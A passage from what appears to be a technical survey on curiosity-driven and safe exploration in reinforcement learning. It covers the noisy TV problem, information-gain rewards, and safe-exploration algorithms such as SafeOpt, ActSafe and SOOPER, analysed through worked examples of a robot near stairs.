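Planning over beliefs is difficult to compute because the belief becomes part of the state. For VIME's Walker2D model, the belief consists of 14,376 numbers, so the state would grow from 20 numbers to 14,396, and the planner would have to work out how each possible observation changes all of them. Exact beliefs take a lot of computation even without planning. Caron and colleagues point out that training an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, and that the agent needs one for each state dimension and another for the reward. Walker2D would need 21 Gaussian processes, each requiring a thousand times as much computation for ten times as much data.

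An agent could also handle the reviewer's case by ranking actions by the highest reward it still considers possible. Since 9 is less than 10, it would ignore the uncertain action. This takes far less computation, but it works only if the agent's upper limits are reliable.

### The noisy TV

Schmidhuber described this flaw in 1991, and researchers now call it the noisy TV problem. The name comes from the example of an agent that is rewarded for prediction errors and never leaves a television showing random static.

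Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) implemented the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a task reward only for reaching the farthest room. It never got there without a curiosity bonus, but with a bonus for prediction errors it usually learned to get there every time. When the researchers added a TV and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still solved the maze after long training.

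Randomness in a game's controls can cause the same problem as a TV. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tested agents on a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeats the player's last action. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not reliably predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400. An agent whose bonus came from predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network, which is deterministic, scored 8,152.

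Another early remedy was to measure prediction errors only in features that the agent's actions can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent has a remote control for the TV, because the agent's actions then affect the static.

Exact information gain gives the agent no reward for watching a screen that it knows shows static. The next image $s'$ has the same probability under every setting of the model's parameters $\theta$, so $p(s'|\theta)=p(s')$. Bayes' rule then leaves the agent's belief about $\theta$ unchanged, and the KL divergence is zero however surprising the image is.

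An agent that doesn't know this in advance can take a long time to learn it. Suppose the screen has 64 by 64 black or white pixels, and the model treats each pixel like the unknown lever, with its own unknown probability of being white. The first image has an expected gain of 0.193 nats per pixel, or about 790 nats. Finding out whether a dark patch is a staircase gains at most 0.69 nats. After $n$ images, the expected gain from another is about $4096/(2n)$ nats, so the agent has to watch about 3,000 images before the gain falls below 0.69 nats. If the model assumed one shared probability for all the pixels, the gain would fall below that level almost immediately.

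### When the noise model is wrong

An approximate information gain also depends on the noise level assumed in the model. Suppose our robot can measure an unknown quantity in each of two places, and its model uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for both. That is correct for the quiet place, but the true standard deviation in the noisy place is 3. After $n$ visits to each, the average bonus is about $1/(2n)$ nats in the quiet place and $9/(2n)$ in the noisy one. Errors three times as large move the belief three times as far, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that movement. The bonuses become equal only when the robot has visited the noisy place nine times as often. If the model had the right noise level for each place, both bonuses would be about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ visits to each.

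These bonuses shrink over time, but VIME divides them by a running median, which largely cancels the decrease, so the noisy place keeps its advantage.

A model that learns how the noise varies can avoid this. In MountainCar, Caron and colleagues made the noise stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley, and used an ensemble in which each member predicts the noise level. The expected information gain fell towards zero in nearly the same way as with constant noise, while prediction error and total predictive uncertainty levelled off well above zero.

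*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress instead. Its method, LPM, uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict the size of the error the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is that expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On static, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward is about zero.

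They tested it on a version of MountainCar with an extra control. Setting the control above zero froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Exploration reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
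| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Ensemble disagreement, the closest of these to information gain, lost a third of its coverage. Some of that loss would occur even if the agent were not attracted to noise, because the car stands still whenever the agent triggers the noise. LPM's coverage under noise varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so five runs are not enough to establish that LPM beats the ensemble.

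Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. They prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. A lower bound does not guarantee that the two rank all transitions in the same order. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, the assumption that caused the trouble for our robot.

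Ensembles did better in a test by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026). *CIG* compared seven exploration rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent has to find keys and open doors. When the researchers added a noisy TV, the methods without ensembles hardly ever completed a task, while Plan2Explore and the paper's own method, CIG, kept succeeding throughout training. All the methods used the same kind of world model, so the exploration reward was the main difference between them.

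CIG starts from ensemble disagreement and subtracts whatever earlier steps of the same imagined rollout would already have revealed. This stops the agent from counting one discovery several times within a plan. If $K$ is the disagreement at a step, $R$ is the redundant part and $N$ is the estimated noise, the reward is $\ln(K+N-R)$. A single noise estimate covers the whole environment, so a very noisy TV could make all the other rewards more alike. With no redundancy and $N=0.1$, a step with disagreement 1 earns 1.7 more than a step with disagreement 0.1. If the TV raised $N$ to 10, the difference would be only 0.09. The tests do not show serious damage from this, but it is another way an incorrect noise model can distort exploration.

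In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by training a second network to estimate how much prediction error will remain after learning. The agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random cells, their agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents using raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

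The estimated floor also includes errors caused by the model's limitations. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a small network, since the agent doesn't waste time on what it cannot learn. However, a robot whose network is too small to predict its motion on stairs would learn to treat stairs as noise and explore them less, without getting better at predicting a fall.

### A choice that cannot be undone

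Even when an agent's beliefs are exact and no noise model is wrong, rewards can lead it to miss information permanently. Viteri and colleagues prove this for a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

The agent's first action puts the machine in one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays blank. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display on. In both modes, the agent then alternates between seeing the display and checking the alarm. In play mode, the display shows a colour chosen by a fair coin and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it learns nothing from the display.

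Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the history collected under one could be used to reproduce what the other would have seen. An agent that inspects can reproduce what it would have seen in play mode by copying its record of the alarm and generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent that plays cannot reproduce the inspection result, because at any finite time silence might mean either that the alarm will never ring or that it will ring later. It can do no better than toss a coin. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its worst-case error in reproducing the inspection result is $(1-s)/2$, however long it watches.

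Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, but several common rewards favour play mode:

- With a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th appearance of an observation, every optimal policy skips inspection if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. After inspection nearly every observation is the same, while the active display provides more variety.
- With a reward for surprise, a form of prediction error, every optimal policy skips inspection at any discount factor between 0 and 1. Both modes start with two bits of surprise, but in play mode the random colour adds another bit every time the agent looks at the display.
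- Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it later observes. Optimal policies skip inspection at every such discount factor, and also if the agent maximises its long-run average, because the buttons control only an active display.

Information gain favours inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1. In the example, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first check, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. This belief has an entropy of 2 bits. Inspection provides one bit immediately, and the alarm checks then provide another bit on average. In play mode, both bits come from the checks. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing is worth 1.27. At 0.99, the values are 1.96 and 1.91.

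Without discounting, the total over an infinite horizon is exactly 2 bits for every policy, so an agent may skip the inspection and still maximise the total.

Whether this tie is a failure depends on the standard. After ten silent checks, the agent in play mode gives a future alarm a probability of only 1 in 1,025. On average over its prior, it will soon know almost everything. But if the alarm first sounds at the thousandth check, the agent will spend most of the time before then nearly certain of the wrong answer. Viteri and colleagues require a small error in every possible world, including the unlikely ones. This standard is demanding for exploration in general but natural for safety, because an accident may happen in an unlikely world.

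They also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a probability above zero, any strict improvement in exploration increases the undiscounted total of information gain. If some policy can reproduce the observations of all the others, the policies with the highest total are exactly the ones that can do so. The proof uses the fact that if the average error across worlds is $\varepsilon$, the error in any single world is at most $\varepsilon/a$, where $a$ is the smallest prior probability of any world. For example, with $a=0.01$, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in every world. This argument fails in the alarm example, which has infinitely many worlds and no smallest probability.

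No reward can lead an agent to discover everything if each option rules out learning something else. In another of their examples, two bits are unknown, and the first action reveals one but makes the other permanently inaccessible. A better objective can only change which bit the agent misses.

These results concern policies that maximise each objective exactly, using exact beliefs and a given set of possible worlds. They involve no trial-and-error learning, so they do not predict how VIME would behave in training. An agent that practises in a simulator can also inspect in one run and play in the next, so a choice that is permanent within a run need not be permanent for the learner. A robot that has to learn within a single run cannot undo such a choice by starting again.

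### Learning from accidents

In the alarm example, inspection permanently switches off the display, and information gain does not penalize this. The agent would make the same choice if inspecting also ruined everything else in the room, because the reward depends only on its beliefs about the alarm. Empowerment falls when the display is lost, but only because the agent loses some control. Damage to something the agent could never influence would not reduce empowerment.

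Novelty bonuses have the same gap. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes agents that kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the rewards they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. The paper suggests that such situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

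Curious agents may still avoid dying in games. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was just another transition. Their agents tended to stay alive anyway, because dying sent them back to the beginning, where little was new to them. A robot that falls down the stairs doesn't return to a familiar start, and the fall itself is new, so curiosity may not discourage it from falling.

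Suppose our robot can answer a yes-or-no question about the stairs, with both answers equally likely, by driving over the edge, but the fall would destroy it. It would gain 0.69 nats of information from the fall. If it stays on the floor, it expects to gain 0.05 nats at every step, for a discounted total of $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$ nats at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that maximises only information would drive over the edge because it expects to learn more that way.

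If the robot expected to gain 0.1 nats per step, staying would be worth 1 nat and it would keep exploring the floor. Only the loss of future learning deters it from falling, and that loss shrinks as it learns about the room. Unless a separate constraint forbids the fall, the robot is therefore most likely to destroy itself when the fall is the only thing left to learn about.

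## Using uncertainty to keep exploration within a safety budget

To keep the robot off the stairs, a constraint must rule out the dangerous route before the robot takes it. The robot therefore has to predict how much harm a policy would cause, using a partly learned dynamics model. To allow for the model's errors, the methods in this section judge each policy by the worst outcome consistent with the data.

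### Planning for the worst plausible model

For each state and action, written together as $z$, the model predicts dimension $j$ of the next state with a mean $\mu_j(z)$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_j(z)$. The confidence set contains every dynamics function $f$ that stays within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\big\{f:\ |f_j(z)-\mu_j(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(z)\ \text{ for all } z \text{ and } j\big\}$$

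Safety proofs need a strict form of calibration, in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie in this set everywhere and after every episode. Intervals that are usually right at each point can still fail this condition. With $\beta=2$ and Gaussian errors, the truth lies outside the interval at any one point 4.6% of the time. Over 100 points with independent errors, it lies outside at least one interval 99% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes a $\beta$ of about 3.5. Errors at nearby points tend to be similar, so the $\beta$ needed in practice is smaller.

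For Gaussian processes, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\Big(\gamma+1+\ln\frac{d_x}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state dimensions, $\gamma$ is the most information the data so far could have provided, and $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior prediction. With $B=1$, $\gamma=10$, $d_x=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 6.4. The designer has to supply $B$ in advance.

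Let $J_c(\pi,f)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if $f$ were the true dynamics. A pessimistic agent judges the policy by

$$P(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}}J_c(\pi,f)$$

and runs it only if $P(\pi)$ is within the safety budget $d$. If the true dynamics are in the confidence set, the true expected cost cannot exceed $P(\pi)$, so the policy is safe.

Suppose our robot has a budget of 3, and we define a policy's worst plausible cost as its predicted cost plus $\beta=2$ standard deviations of that prediction. Policy A stays on the checked floor, and policy B crosses the dark patch.

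| Policy | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | No |
| B, after more data | 2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | Yes |

The robot would learn far more from B. If each run measures a policy's cost with a noise of 0.5, one run of B has an expected information gain of 0.63 nats, against 0.02 for A. But the robot can't run B until data from policies it already accepts have halved the uncertainty about B's cost. Those data help only if the model relates the costs of those policies to B's. Even learning the exact cost of an accepted policy would halve B's standard deviation only if the errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.87. The new data could also raise B's predicted cost, and B might then stay barred.

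Now suppose the model's uncertainty estimates are half what they should be. B's estimated standard deviation is then 0.4 from the start, so its upper bound is 2.8 and the robot runs B at once. With Gaussian errors, the model's estimated chance that B's cost exceeds the budget is 0.6%, but the true chance is 11%.

### SafeOpt and the growth of a safe set

Pessimism alone could keep the robot on its checked patch of floor forever. The robot also needs to use the results of safe behaviour to certify new behaviour as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) solved this with an algorithm called SafeOpt, for the simpler problem of choosing from a finite list of settings. Each setting $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$ and is unsafe if $f(x) < h$, where $h$ is a threshold. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting known to be safe.

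A Gaussian process gives each setting a confidence interval with lower end $\ell(x)$ and upper end $u(x)$. Sui and colleagues also assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. SafeOpt then certifies a new setting $x'$ if some certified setting $x$ satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\ge h$$

Say our robot wants to find its best top speed, $f$ measures its stability when braking, and the safety threshold $h$ is 0. Stability changes by at most 2 units for each 1 m/s change in speed. At the known safe speed of 0.5 m/s, the lower bound on $f$ is 0.6, which certifies speeds up to 0.8 m/s as safe. If tests at 0.8 m/s give a lower bound of 0.4, the limit rises to 1.0 m/s. If tests at 1.0 m/s then give a lower bound of 0.1, the limit rises only to 1.05 m/s, so progress slows as the lower bound nears the threshold.

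If the robot shook dangerously between 1.1 and 1.3 m/s but ran smoothly at 1.5, SafeOpt would never find the smooth range. To certify speeds beyond the dangerous band, it would need a margin so large that it would also certify the speeds inside the band, which cannot happen if $L$ is correct. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the starting set, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall.

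SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those whose tests might certify new settings as safe. A simpler method always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound on its value. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-value settings at the edge of the safe set, where a test would have let the set grow. Over 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value. A safe agent may therefore need to seek information even if its only aim is reward, because the best behaviour can lie outside what it has certified so far.

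Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every tested setting is safe and SafeOpt finds a nearly optimal reachable setting after finitely many tests. The proof uses very wide intervals, with a multiplier of

$$\sqrt{2B+300\,\gamma\ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

standard deviations at test $t$. With $B=1$, $\gamma=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier at the hundredth test is about 810, which would certify almost nothing in practice.

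SafeOpt was also tested on film ratings, where a film rated below the average counted as unsafe, and on muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries. It very rarely made unsafe choices on the film data and behaved similarly on the spinal data, while a standard algorithm without the safety constraint soon made unsafe choices on both. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) then used SafeOpt to tune a flying robot's controller.

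### Staying where recovery is possible

A moving robot can take an action that is harmless in itself but leads to a state from which the robot can't recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) therefore defines safety as the ability to return to a target state, such as a balanced position. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy brings the system back to the target without leaving the set.

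To certify such a region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step lowers $v$ throughout the region where $v\le c$, the system stays in that region and approaches the target. The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it uses an upper bound on the next value of $v$:

$$u(x)=v\big(\mu(x)\big)+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

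where $L_v$ limits how fast $v$ can change. Suppose a state has $v=5$, the predicted next value is 4, $L_v=1$ and $\beta=2$. With $\sigma=0.3$, the upper bound is 4.6 and the state passes. With $\sigma=0.8$, it is 5.6 and the state fails. The algorithm checks the states on a grid and requires an extra margin to cover those in between.

The agent then looks for a policy with a large certified region and tries the actions whose outcomes are most uncertain, provided they are sure to keep it inside that region. It adds the results to its model and repeats. The current policy serves as a backup when exploration reaches the edge of the region. Wendl and colleagues later built a method around a similar fallback.

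Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region always lies within the true one and the agent never leaves it while collecting data. Once the agent has collected enough data, it has also explored at least as much as a hypothetical learner that knows, to within a fixed accuracy, the effects of actions in its safe set.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction. The certified region grew over 50 data points, and the pendulum never fell. However, they fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical intervals were too conservative. They note that this value gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. The experiment therefore used narrower intervals than the theorem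 requires.

The grid also becomes impractical in high dimensions. With 10 points per dimension, a 20-dimensional state like Walker2D's would need $10^{20}$ points. According to As and colleagues, the method also needs a simulator that can produce transitions on request, which an agent learning from ordinary episodes doesn't have.

### ActSafe's objective and guarantee

ActSafe applies pessimism to whole policies and learns from complete episodes. In its first phase, it ignores the task reward and looks for the policy that passes through the most uncertain parts of the model:

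$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\|\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_n$ contains the models that have been in every confidence set so far, and $\mathcal{S}_n$ contains the policies certified as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe enters its second phase and maximises the task reward within the safe set.

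The optimistic model used for planning and the worst-case model used for the safety check can contradict each other. For a route across the dark patch, the robot may assume that the patch leads to an unexplored room when it estimates how much it would learn, but that the patch is a staircase it would fall down when it estimates the harm.

The safe set grows in much the same way as SafeOpt's. A policy $\pi$ joins if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

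$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where $P_n$ is the worst-case cost over $\mathcal{M}_n$, and $D$ limits how much the true costs of the two policies can differ. This rule can be extremely cautious. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each costing at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that changing an action changes the immediate cost and the next state by at most the same amount. If a certified policy has a worst-case cost of 5 and the budget is 25, the rule admits a new policy only if its actions differ by about 0.0002 on average.

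The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget.
- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and every policy is continuous.
- As in the theory behind OPAX, the noise is Gaussian with a known, constant variance, and the dynamics are smooth in the sense the kernel defines. These conditions ensure that the model is calibrated.

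The continuity assumption is a problem for our robot. A few millimetres at the top of the stairs can separate a safe stop from a fall, so the dynamics may change abruptly there. The assumption also excludes a cost of 1 for each fall, because that cost is discontinuous.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. Single episodes can still go over it. As and colleagues also prove that, after enough episodes, ActSafe can find a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best one reachable in $H$ expansions of the safe set. The required number of episodes $n^*$ satisfies

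$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4}\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stayed constant, the bound would grow as $T^6$, so doubling the episode length $T$ would multiply it by 64. For the 1,000-step episodes in some of their experiments, $T^6$ is $10^{18}$. The theorem shows that learning takes a finite number of episodes, but the bound is too large to help plan an experiment.

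### What the practical version gives up

The exact algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, according to As and colleagues. Their practical version drops $D$ and checks directly that a policy's worst-case cost over the current confidence set is within the budget. This check still ensures safety if the true dynamics are in the set. It can also admit a policy unlike any the agent has tried, which the original rule would exclude.

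Finding the exact worst case is usually intractable too. In the tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe simulates several rollouts, drawing each next state from the model's prediction, and uses the highest cost among them. This can miss unlikely outcomes with high costs. With 10 rollouts, the highest cost is below the 95th percentile 60% of the time. The Gaussian process version also replaces the hard limit with a large penalty for exceeding it.

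For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of latent dynamics models. It adds a charge for their disagreement to the predicted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, this is an upper bound on the true cost. But As and colleagues tune $\lambda$, so they have no proof that their value is large enough. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a predicted cost of 15 and a total disagreement of 40, ignoring discounting. The policy is accepted with $\lambda=0.1$, which gives 19, but rejected with $\lambda=0.5$, which gives 35.

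To keep policy updates within the budget, ActSafe uses an optimiser called LBSGD, which adds a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit. LBSGD's own guarantee assumes unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, a condition that As and colleagues acknowledge they can't formally meet.

The image-based version also has no certified policy to start from, because a neural network with random weights cannot establish that anything is safe. Instead, the agent collects data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, with no penalty for safety violations. These steps make up 4% of the 5 million training steps. Such a warm-up could be acceptable in a laboratory with padded walls, but our robot could fall down the stairs.

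### Safety and reward in the experiments

The tests with Gaussian processes are the closest to the theory. In one, the agent had to explore the motion of a pendulum without letting it swing too fast, with a safety budget of zero. In the other, it controlled a cart with a pole attached and was penalised for moving too far from the centre. After ten episodes of exploration, the agent used its model to plan how to swing the pole up.

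ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning in either test. OPAX, which Sukhija and colleagues formulated without a safety constraint, was unsafe, as was a version of ActSafe that planned with only the mean prediction. The learned model therefore kept exploration safe only when planning allowed for the model's uncertainty. This safety came with a lower final reward than the other two methods achieved. As and colleagues plot the difference but don't quantify it.

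The image-based tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and a safety budget of 25 per episode. A simple robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than three earlier methods. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method. As and colleagues attribute this difference to the caution needed for safety. With a four-legged robot, ActSafe again stayed safe but earned moderately less reward than LAMBDA.

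In sparse-reward versions of the tasks, ActSafe did much better than an agent that used the same safety constraint but pursued only the task reward. ActSafe exceeded the budget once, in the goal-reaching task. As with SafeOpt, exploring for information helped the agent reach behaviour that a search driven only by reward missed.

Restricting exploration can even reduce the number of steps an agent needs. On a sparse-reward version of the cart task, OPAX had not explored enough to do the task after a million steps and needed 1.25 million to find an optimal policy. ActSafe succeeded with a million exploration steps because it avoided the unsafe part of the state space. OPAX also violated the constraint in both runs. How much reward an agent gives up for safety therefore depends on whether the useful states are inside the safe region.

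Other tests show that the uncertainty estimate was only partly responsible for ActSafe's safety. When As and colleagues replaced LBSGD with another optimiser, the agent exceeded the budget even after the same warm-up. They also trained agents for 300,000 steps in one environment and then changed the motor strength and floor damping. Without LBSGD and pessimism, the agents did not always stay safe after the change. However, pessimism sometimes reduced their task reward.

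### Checking every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues, who include ActSafe's lead author, argue that methods of this kind are often too conservative. They also point out that replacing the worst-case calculation with a heuristic loses the original guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples complete dynamics models and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened budget in every one.

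A policy is less likely to pass the check when it is tested against more models. Policy B in the earlier example has a predicted cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the sampled costs are Gaussian and we ignore the tighter budget, B would pass a check against five models 57% of the time and a check against 20 models 11% of the time.

The theory asks for enough samples that at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. For a Gaussian process, a sufficient number is

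$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where $\phi$ grows as the required match becomes closer. With $B=2$, $\phi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 66,000 models for two state dimensions and 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough to obtain safe policies in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers. Their method still needs a starting policy that is safe under every model considered plausible at the outset.

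SBSRL uses a constraint to make the agent explore, instead of a separate exploration phase or an information bonus. The agent pursues the task reward as long as its planned trajectory is uncertain enough to be informative. Otherwise, the constraint forces it to choose a more informative one. Vignola and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on a real robot, and report safe and efficient exploration in both.

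### Safe exploration with less computation

Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate, which is a problem for a robot with a small onboard computer. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues presented CoLSafe-MDP, which estimates the safety of each place from a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes only the running totals for places within a fixed radius, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data the agent has.

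The method assumes a finite set of states, a safe starting set, a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and noise without extreme outliers. It also assumes that the agent already knows where every action leads, so the agent has to learn only how safe and how rewarding each state is. This suits a rover that drives reliably between squares on a map, but not a robot that doesn't yet know how it will move on stairs. Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers every state the agent enters, not just the expected cost, and the agent enters a new state only if it can also get back.

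The error bound for each place has one part that allows for noise and another, $L$ times the averaging radius, for real differences between nearby places. In a test on a grid of 400 squares, Murali and colleagues set $L$ to 0.08, the radius to 1 and the noise to 0.04. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More data shrinks only the noise part, so the bound can't fall below 0.08.

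Another experiment simulated a rover on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes, and then earned more reward. It never entered an unsafe state, while the other method did so once. The paper also lists 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for the other method, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct squares.

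The Mars test kept $L$ at 0.08 and measured safety by the tangent of the slope. The assumption therefore fails wherever the ground steepens from 25 to 29 degrees within one unit of distance, which could easily happen around a crater. One run without violations does not show that the guarantee applied there. CoLSafe-MDP takes less computing time than the Gaussian process method, but it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, which means more driving.

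## Switching to a cautious policy during exploration

ActSafe has to certify a policy before the agent runs it. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) instead lets the agent run an uncertified policy and switches to a known cautious one before the budget could run out. Our robot could then drive towards the dark patch under an uncertified policy, as long as it could still turn back within the budget.

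### The switching rule

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the run so far to the predicted cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy to the end. It allows the action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The prediction $Q_c$ is deliberately pessimistic:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

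The rollout starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the cautious policy $\hat\pi$ inside the learned model. As in ActSafe's image-based version, a penalty for the model's epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$ replaces the search for the worst plausible model. If an action fails the test, the agent follows the cautious policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose our robot has a budget of 3 and its cautious policy is to turn round and drive slowly back to the checked floor. Ignoring discounting, a run might go like this:

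| Position | Cost so far | Predicted cost of one more step, then retreat | Uncertainty charge | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked floor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Continue |
| Near the dark patch | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | Continue |
| Edge of the patch | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | Switch |

The robot can still retreat from the edge of the patch within its limit, because the total of 2.4 at the previous position already included that retreat.

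Wendl and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. But the test counts only cost that has already occurred, so a risk that the robot takes and survives doesn't count against the budget. Say the budget is 0.1 falls per run and each pass along the stairs has a 9% chance of a fall. The test allows the first pass because 0.09 is below 0.1. If the robot doesn't fall, its cost so far is still zero and it may pass again. The chance of a fall is 17% over two passes and 61% over ten.

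This contradicts the theorem. The published proof averages the cost of retreating over every outcome of the last action, but the robot retreats only after the bad ones. The theorem assumes a continuous cost, and the cost of a fall is discontinuous, but a steep continuous cost has the same effect. If every pass added 0.09 to the cost, whether or not the robot fell, the robot would stop after one pass. The problem also disappears if the environment has no randomness.

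SAILR, an earlier method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), accounts for this accumulation. It overrides an action that would raise the probability of failure by more than $\eta$ compared with the backup policy's choice. Its safety bound adds up these increases to give a term of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that term is 0.1, so the threshold $\eta$ has to be very small.

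Comparing each action with the backup policy also helps in states where the backup policy would fail anyway. A fixed limit on risk would override every action in those states without making the agent safer, while SAILR lets the agent keep looking for actions that avoid the failure.

### Learning to do without the cautious policy

SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. If a simulated action would trigger the switch, the episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. Suppose that estimate is 4. If the agent can find a route worth 7 without triggering the switch, it learns that route, but it does better by letting the cautious policy take over if its best route without the switch is worth only 3.

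This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard algorithms can solve. SAILR also ends the episode at an override, but gives a fixed reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as safe as the backup policy even without overrides. Its reward can fall short of the best policy's by up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P+\varepsilon$$

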